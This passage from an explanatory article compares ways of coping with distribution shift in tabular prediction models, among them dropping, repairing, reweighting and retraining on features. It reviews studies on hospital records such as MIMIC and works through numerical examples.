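The researchers don't dispute the theory, but they doubt that its assumptions hold in typical tables. In their simulations, causal features gave the best results only after a strong shift. They suggest that the full set might do better because, if domains differ only in how common each kind of case is (covariate shift with overlapping data), the best predictor is the same in all of them and removing a useful feature gains nothing. They name two medical problems where causal methods may work better, including predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system,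 which is likely to involve measurement shift.

Malarkkan and colleagues let a program choose the stable features by keeping those that appear most often in the subsets with the best scores. They compared this method with seven other ways of selecting features on 12 data sets, with every method required to keep the same number of features, and reported that theirs did best on all 12. On the six regression tasks, its mean squared error was 6% to 8% below that of the runner-up. On four of the six classification tasks, it raised the F-1 score by 0.013 to 0.032, and on the other two by about 0.14 and 0.15.

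These results compare one small set of features with another. No model in the experiment used all the features, so the results can't show that dropping features was better than keeping them. The researchers also created the shifts themselves, partly by transforming selected groups of features. Some of these shifts may amount to measurement shift, the case that most favours dropping the affected features.

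Some of the paper's numbers conflict. The main results give the full method an F-1 score of 0.762 on a credit-card data set, but a test of its components gives 0.725, which is lower than the runner-up's 0.748. This may be a labelling error, because 0.725 is also the method's score on another credit data set. In the same test, removing the causal part of the method lowered the error on one regression task from 22.9 to 20.3, although it made the results less steady.

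### Sparse models and missing features

A sparse model may be more robust simply because it has fewer features that can go wrong. To test this, researchers trained logistic regressions on intensive-care admissions from 2008 to 2010 in MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital database, and tested them on admissions from 2017 to 2019. The models predicted death in hospital, long stays, sepsis and need for a ventilator. Those that used all the features became significantly worse at predicting long stays and sepsis on the later admissions.

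Two selection methods kept only 3.7% to 12.6% of the features. One was L1 regularisation, which sets many coefficients to zero, and the other removed features and retrained the model. The resulting models predicted about as well as the full ones in both periods, so removing most of the features did not protect the models against changes in the data.

They also tried causal selection. Using a wider set of possible causes made the predicted probabilities for long stays more accurate in the later period without harming performance in the earlier one, but it did not do so for the other three outcomes. Retraining was more effective. When the researchers kept the features chosen from the 2008–2010 data but refitted the sparse models on 2017–2019 data, the models generally did as well as those trained on all the features from the later period.

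Many features in hospital records overlap, which probably explains why the models could lose so many of them. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, show how much worse a model can perform when features go missing and nobody refits it. They trained models on 12 tabular datasets, then replaced some features in the test data with their training means or, for categorical features, with the most common value. The table shows average results for CatBoost, a boosted-tree model that was among the most accurate before any features went missing.

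| Features missing | Accuracy, two classes | Accuracy, more than two classes | Root mean squared error, numerical outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −3.5% | −4.3% | +25% |
| 40% | −10.5% | −12.3% | +64% |
| 60% | −15.5% | −23.2% | +92% |
| 80% | −23.8% | −37.4% | +135% |
| 100% | −33.2% | −51.6% | +167% |

The changes are relative to the score with all the features. A simple neural network lost less. With 20% of the features missing, its error on numerical outcomes rose by 3%, and with all of them missing it rose by 25%. A small loss doesn't always mean a model is better, because some of the steadiest models made poor predictions to begin with and had less accuracy to lose.

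The loss in performance depended on both the number of missing features and their importance. Cheng and colleagues summed the correlations between the missing features and the outcome, and this sum had a correlation of 0.74 with the loss in performance. Losing a feature with little relation to the outcome sometimes improved the predictions. A shift filter that ignores the outcome can't distinguish these features from the important ones.

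These figures overstate the loss in performance from dropping a feature and refitting the model, because the refitted model can rely more on the remaining features. Cheng and colleagues also trained models on tables without the missing features, and these models consistently did better than the original models with filled-in values. This agrees with the earlier calculation for a blood test that the laboratory stops reporting. A feature that has shifted but still carries information is different, because the original model can continue to use it.

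### When removal helped

Removing features clearly helped when the model relied on a feature that failed in the test data and other features could replace it. In the biographies, gender stopped predicting profession, but words about teaching and nursing were as useful as before, so deleting the gendered words worked. The intensive-care records also had many overlapping features, but the sparse methods selected features for their usefulness in the old data, so they did not target the ones that would later fail.

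These cases did not all involve a large shift. Gender probably had the same distribution in both samples of biographies, and the surgical text filter came from a random split. Only the public data sets in Uber's experiment combined large shifts with fairly consistent gains. Their training and test rows were almost completely separable, so some features may have taken values in the test data that were rare or absent in training. A tree can't learn a useful rule for such values and may treat them all like the nearest values in the training data. Such a shift is much more extreme than a change of a tenth of a standard deviation in a feature's mean.

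The larger gains also involved refitting the model. Refitting raised the profession classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to 93.1%, and Uber trained its targeting model only after filtering the features. An analyst who only sets the flagged columns to zero or to their mean may conclude that dropping them is harmful, when the actual problem is that the old model was trained to use them.

A better test of a shift filter would compare three models on a later labelled period: one with all the features, one without the flagged features, and one that instead drops an equal number of unflagged features of similar importance. If both smaller models beat the full one, the table had too many features. If only the model without the flagged features does better, their shift probably caused the harm. The analyst should also score all three on held-out rows from the training period, because an equally large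 gain there, as at Uber, suggests the original model had a problem unrelated to shift.

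## Repairing, reweighting and retraining instead of dropping

Dropping a shifted feature often discards information about the outcome. Repair is the first alternative to try, and it needs no labels from the new data if the analyst knows what changed. Reweighting the training data needs no new labels either, but it corrects only covariate shift. Retraining on recent cases handles more kinds of shift but requires knowing their outcomes.

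### A hospital changes its record system

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, studied MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The public version hides the dates of care, but the researchers got permission to see the real years, which ran from 2001 to 2012. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, and every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, moved from code 211 to code 220045. In a table with one column per code, the old heart-rate column became empty and a previously empty column began to fill.

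The researchers used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 patients' stays to predict death in intensive care. The inputs were seven demographic columns and 181 codes for laboratory tests and vital signs. For each year, they retrained their models on data from all earlier years and tested them on that year's data.

They then repaired the data by merging the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts. They used expert knowledge to decide which codes stood for the same measurement, then converted the values to common units and averaged them. One concept combined the old and new codes for heart rate, and another combined blood sugar readings from finger-stick, serum and whole-blood tests. The table compares the two versions of the data, with each fall measured from the first test year, 2003.

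| Model | Average AUC, raw codes | Average AUC, concepts | Largest fall, raw codes | Largest fall, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D, a similar network that models missing values | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Yearly retraining did not prevent the drop in performance when models used raw codes. Just after the switch, the training data contained almost no values under the new codes, and most models recovered slowly even as those values accumulated. GRU-D began to recover after about two years.

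The researchers also used principal component analysis, which combines columns that vary together, to reduce the raw data to 68 columns. Models that used these columns did worse over time than models that used the raw codes, probably because each patient's record contained codes from only one system. The method therefore could not use the values to link codes 211 and 220045, which both meant heart rate. Grouping the codes automatically by their text descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models.

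A random split would have hidden this failure. When the researchers mixed the years, compression raised logistic regression's AUC from 0.71 to 0.79.

Merging the codes also raised AUC under a random split, from 0.71 to 0.85 for logistic regression and from 0.82 to 0.86 for the random forest. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having fewer, better-filled columns. This makes the smaller falls in AUC clearer evidence of repair than the higher averages. The main drawback is the expert work, which another hospital would have to repeat for its own codes. But a shift filter that compared the years before and after the switch would have flagged all 181 codes and left the model with only the seven demographic columns.

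### Simple transformations

Some features shift only because of how the analyst defines them. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients from 2015 and uses it in 2025. In the training data, year of birth and age carry the same information. But in 2025, a model that uses year of birth treats a 60-year-old as a 50-year-old. If the distribution of patients' ages has not changed, the average year of birth has moved by ten years, or 0.67 standard deviations when ages have a standard deviation of 15. Replacing year of birth with age removes this shift without losing information.

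Ratios can do the same for amounts of money. If inflation raises both incomes and debts by 20%, both features shift, but debt divided by income does not.

Converting values to ranks removes a wider range of changes. For example, an analyst can replace each blood test result with its percentile among that month's patients. A change of units or an added constant then has no effect, because the patients stay in the same order. However, percentiles also hide real changes, such as a month in which every patient is sicker than usual.

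Centring, which subtracts each sample's own mean, has the same drawback. In the earlier example, the length of a patient's stay was the sum of frailty, a blood test and noise. Centring reduces the mean squared error from 5 to 1 if new equipment adds 2 to every blood test, but raises it from 1 to 5 if the patients' true values have risen by 2.

Even so, centring does better than dropping the test, which gives errors of 2 and 6 in the same two cases. Centring does better because it keeps the variation between the new patients. An analyst who distrusts a feature's average level, but not the differences between patients, should usually centre the feature instead of dropping it.

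Centring a shifted feature can be worse than dropping it when another feature explains the shift. In the earlier example where frailer patients had higher blood test results, keeping both features gave an error of 1, and dropping the blood test gave 1.19. Centring only the blood test gave 4.24, because it removed a real rise that the patients' frailty explained.

*Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning* (Ying, Gong and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFT, a program that automates the search for transformations. SAFT first builds many sets of combined features, such as sums and products, and scores each set by how well a model predicts with it. A neural network learns to predict these scores. SAFT then searches for a set that scores well and whose close variants also score well, on the theory that such a set will lose less accuracy when the data shift. It also standardises the data before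 transforming them and reverses the standardisation afterwards.

SAFT beat ten other transformation methods on 12 of 16 public tables and tied for first on three. Some margins were small, such as an F-1 score of 0.734 against 0.730 on one wine dataset. The main comparison did not include the original features, so it can't show that transforming them was better than leaving them alone.

The shifts may also have been slight. The researchers kept a table if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level found a shift in any feature, and they mention no correction for multiple tests. Without one, a table with 50 independent, unshifted features would still be kept 92% of the time.

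### Replacing values automatically

DataFix, the program that Barrabés and colleagues developed to find corrupted features, can also replace their values:

1. Discard the test values of the flagged features.
2. Fill the gaps in three ways: from similar training rows, by linear regression on the other features, and by random draws from the training values.
3. Keep the version that a classifier finds hardest to tell from the training data.
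4. If the estimated total variation distance is still 0.1 or more, find the rows that the classifier recognises as test rows and replace their filled-in values with more plausible ones.
5. Train a new classifier and repeat step 4 until the distance is small enough or stops falling.

In the researchers' experiments, data corrected by DataFix resembled the clean data more closely than data corrected by 13 other methods. But making the data similar is the right aim only if the feature's true distribution has not changed. If patients have really become sicker, DataFix would replace their correct test results with values typical of healthier patients.

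The researchers also trained prediction models on the corrected data and tested them on clean data. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) for the Musk2 data set. The columns differ in how many uncorrupted features the model could use alongside the corrected ones.

| Treatment of the corrupted features | All uncorrupted features | Half of them | None |
|---|---|---|---|
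| Original values, before corruption | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| DataFix | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.902 |
| Column mean | 0.961 | 0.952 | 0.500 |

A column filled with its mean is constant, so training a model with it amounts to dropping the feature. Dropping therefore did about as well as DataFix when the other features were intact. The same was true in a regression task on household energy use, where the root mean squared error was 0.083 with the mean and 0.080 with DataFix. Filling the gaps with the mean also did better than several more complicated methods on both tasks.

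This result makes sense because DataFix estimates the new values from the other features, which the model can already use directly. Automatic replacement is most useful when the analyst can't refit the model. In the earlier example, the laboratory stops reporting a blood test that has a correlation of 0.9 with frailty. Filling in the training mean gives the existing model an error of 2. Estimating the missing results from frailty lowers the error to 1.19, the same as dropping the test and refitting. Converting units or merging codes is better than replacing values or dropping the feature, because it keeps the real readings.

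### Reweighting the training data

Importance weighting, the correction that Shimodaira studied, weights each training row by the ratio of its test density to its training density. An analyst can estimate this ratio with the same classifier that adversarial validation uses. If the classifier gives a training row a probability c(x) of being a test row, the row's weight is

w(x) = (n_train / n_test) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

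The first factor corrects for the different numbers of rows. Suppose there are 10,000 training patients, 20% of them older, and 1,000 test patients, half of them older. The combined table has 2,000 older training patients and 500 older test patients, so c is 0.2 for an older patient. The odds are 0.25, and multiplying by 10 gives a weight of 2.5. The same calculation gives younger patients a weight of 0.625. The analyst then fits the model with each row's loss multiplied by its weight. Each row should be scored by a classifier fitted without that row, because an overfitted classifier gives extreme weights.

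Uneven weights make the fit noisier, because a few rows have most of the influence. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the age example it is 6,400, so for many purposes the 10,000 weighted rows are worth about as much as 6,400 unweighted ones.

The usable share of the data shrinks quickly as more features shift. If a feature follows a bell curve and its mean moves by δ standard deviations, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is exp(δ²), so the usable share is exp(−δ²). For independent features the shares multiply, so if d features each move by half a standard deviation, the usable share is exp(−0.25d). The table also gives the AUC of the best classifier for separating training rows from test rows.

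| Features shifted by half a standard deviation | Best AUC | Usable share | Effective rows out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 78% | 7,788 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 61% | 6,065 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 29% | 2,865 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 8% | 821 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.7% | 67 |

An analyst can thus use the AUC from adversarial validation to tell when weighting is likely to fail. For bell-shaped features, an AUC of 0.98 corresponds to about two effective rows out of 10,000. This may be why weighting lowered the test AUC on all six drifting public data sets in the Uber study, where the adversarial validation AUC was between 0.98 and 1.00.

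Dropping shifted features that don't help prediction can keep more of the data usable after reweighting. Suppose ten features have each moved by half a standard deviation, but only two of them help predict the outcome. Weights based on all ten leave 8% of the data usable, whereas weights based on the two useful features leave 61%. If the other eight add nothing once the model has those two, dropping them from both the model and the weights loses no information. The analyst needs labelled data to judge which features are useful, because the size of a feature's shift doesn't show whether it helps prediction.

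Another remedy is to make the weights less extreme by capping them or raising them to a power between 0 and 1. With ten shifted features, taking the square root of each weight increases the usable share from 8% to 54%, but it corrects only part of the shift.

Shimodaira showed that even perfect weights help only if the model is too simple to capture the true relationship. They don't correct measurement shift or concept shift. When new equipment adds 2 to every blood test, weighting gives more influence to training patients whose true results were high. The model's coefficients were already correct for those patients, so weighting doesn't change the coefficients and the error remains 5.

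### Retraining on recent cases

An analyst who has labels for recent cases can correct a model without knowing what caused the shift. The smallest correction changes only the model's constant term. After the fault in the blood test, the model's predictions are 2 units too high on average. Estimating this error from ten labelled patients and subtracting it reduces the mean squared error from 5 to about 1.1. If the rise was real, the same step raises the error only from 1 to about 1.1.

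If the effect of a feature has changed, the analyst must also re-estimate the coefficients, which takes more data. With noise of variance 1, fitting k parameters to n recent cases adds roughly k/n to the error. Keeping this to 0.1 takes about 30 recent cases for the model with two features and a constant, but about 2,000 for a model with 200 features. Adding older cases reduces the number of recent ones needed, if the older cases are still relevant.

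*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) compared retraining with methods that try to make it unnecessary. The study used intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same Boston hospital, and divided them into four three-year periods between 2008 and 2019. Neural networks predicted death, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. All the records came from the system the hospital adopted in 2008, so the study did not cover the switch to it.

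The largest loss was for sepsis. A model trained on 2008–2010 had an AUC 0.090 lower when the researchers applied it to 2017–2019.

The researchers tested two kinds of method on models trained with data from 2008 to 2016. Domain generalisation compares the training periods and is designed either to learn patterns that hold in all of them or to perform well in the worst one. Unsupervised domain adaptation also uses unlabelled data from 100 to 1,500 patients in the new period, and is designed to make the model's internal features look the same in the training and new periods. Neither did reliably better than ordinary training on the same years. Some versions were significantly better and others significantly worse, but the differences were small. Tuning tended to select settings at which the methods had little influence, and stronger settings did not help.

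Newer data made more difference. Ordinary training on 2008–2016 instead of 2008–2010 raised the AUC on 2017–2019 by up to 0.049. This gain reflects both newer data and more of it. But models trained only on 2017–2019 did better still on some tasks, by up to 0.071, with fewer than half as many training patients. Recency therefore matters apart from the amount of data, although it made little difference for some models that predicted death or ventilation. An earlier experiment with sparse models on the same database also found that refitting on recent patients helped more than selecting features.

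To show what these differences mean in practice, the researchers calculated the errors among 100 new patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis. The model raises an alarm when the estimated risk of sepsis is above 10%.

| Training data | Patients from | Missed cases out of 11 | False alarms out of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
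| 2008–2016, adapted with 1,500 unlabelled new patients | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The adapted model is nearly identical to the ordinary one. The model trained on the newest data raises the fewest false alarms but misses one more case than the models trained on 2008–2016, because the same threshold produces a different trade-off between false alarms and missed cases in each model.

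The last row is a best case, because a hospital can't train on the outcomes of patients it is about to treat. In practice, it should retrain as soon as new outcomes become available. Repair should come first, because yearly retraining on the raw codes still left a fall of 0.29 in the study by Nestor and colleagues.

### Models built to withstand drift

Drift-Resilient TabPFN is a version of the tabular foundation model TabPFN, pretrained on artificial tables in which the causal relations between variables change, so that it would learn to account for drift. Nguyen and colleagues tried it on the 14 data sets they used to compare shift detectors. They report that accuracy on the shifted data fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points, and by 2.2 points on the data sets where the shift was harmful. Every harmful shift remained harmful, and accuracy became measurably worse on three image data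 sets.

This comparison was not a fair test of the model's intended use. Half of the data sets were images or texts, and only one of the seven ordinary tables, the bank's telephone sales records, was split by date. The others were split by properties such as sex, hospital or altitude. The results still show that the model does not protect against shift in general. Nguyen and colleagues recommend running a detector such as CALD first, partly to catch cases where the adapted model is itself the problem.

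Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, published in January, take a different approach with a method called ADAPT. It assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of the past and the present:

1. Fit a separate model, such as a logistic regression, to each past year and to the current year.
2. Form weighted averages of these models' coefficients, and keep the averages that still predict well on held-out current cases.
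3. Choose the coefficients that do best in the worst case among the averages that remain.

The method needs only the coefficients from past years, so a hospital doesn't have to keep or share old patient records to use it. An approximation lets the program solve the third step directly, without repeated training.

The researchers predicted suicide attempts within a year among mental-health patients of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. They compared ADAPT with four alternatives. One of them, TransGLM, uses information from past years that resemble the current one. Another, Maximin, guards against the worst mixture of past years without requiring that mixture to fit current patients.

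The last column of the table shows what percentage of its advantage over guessing a model loses after eight years, compared with a model trained in the test year. For example, a fall in AUC from 0.80 to 0.77 would be a loss of 10%.

| Method | AUC, tested in the training year | AUC on 2020 patients, average of older models | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 7.7% |
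| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.846 | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 0.850 | 18.0% |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.808 | 5.2% |

ADAPT had the best AUC in both tests and also did best when the researchers applied the models to patients at Duke University's hospitals. Maximin lost the least accuracy over time, but mainly because it was less accurate to start with.

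Pooling all years worked better than using only the current one, whereas Guo and colleagues found that the newest data alone sometimes did better than a longer history. The results may differ because suicide attempts are rare, so one year gives too few examples to estimate the effects of more than 100 features well.

How the researchers prepared the features also contributed to these results. The hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes during the study, but the researchers had grouped related codes into broader diagnoses before fitting any model. All five methods therefore started from data with much the same repair as the 68 clinical concepts. ADAPT itself protects only against changes that resemble earlier ones, and Xiong and colleagues say that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would need other measures.

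### Choosing features before the shift is known

Retraining can only use features that someone has collected. Hanada and colleagues study this problem for a manufacturer that must choose a device's sensors before knowing where customers will use it. Their method represents each possible environment by a set of weights on the training rows, each between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, with an average of 1. Each customer then fits a linear model with an L1 penalty of strength λ to the weighted data.

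In such a model, feature j has a coefficient of zero if

|Σ wᵢαᵢxᵢⱼ| < λ

where the sum runs over the training rows and, for squared-error loss, αᵢ is proportional to the model's error on row i. The model therefore leaves out a feature that is too weakly related to its remaining errors. Checking this for every possible set of weights would take forever, so the method calculates an upper limit that the sum can't exceed under any of them. If the limit is below λ, no customer's model would use the sensor, and the manufacturer can safely remove it. Because the limit is cautious, the method may also keep sensors that nobody needs.

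The researchers applied the method to 16 data sets and found that it could remove fewer features as the range of shifts widened. But even their widest range allowed the weights to change by a total of at most 1 across all rows, which on a table of 8,192 rows is about 0.012% per row on average. In the age example, with 10,000 training rows, the total change is 6,000. The experiments therefore don't show whether the method could remove any features while guarding against a shift of ordinary size. The guarantee covers only covariate shift and this kind of linear model.

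An analyst who drops a feature from the current model can keep recording it in case a later model needs it. This usually costs little if the feature is a column in a database, though a manufacturer has to pay for every extra sensor.
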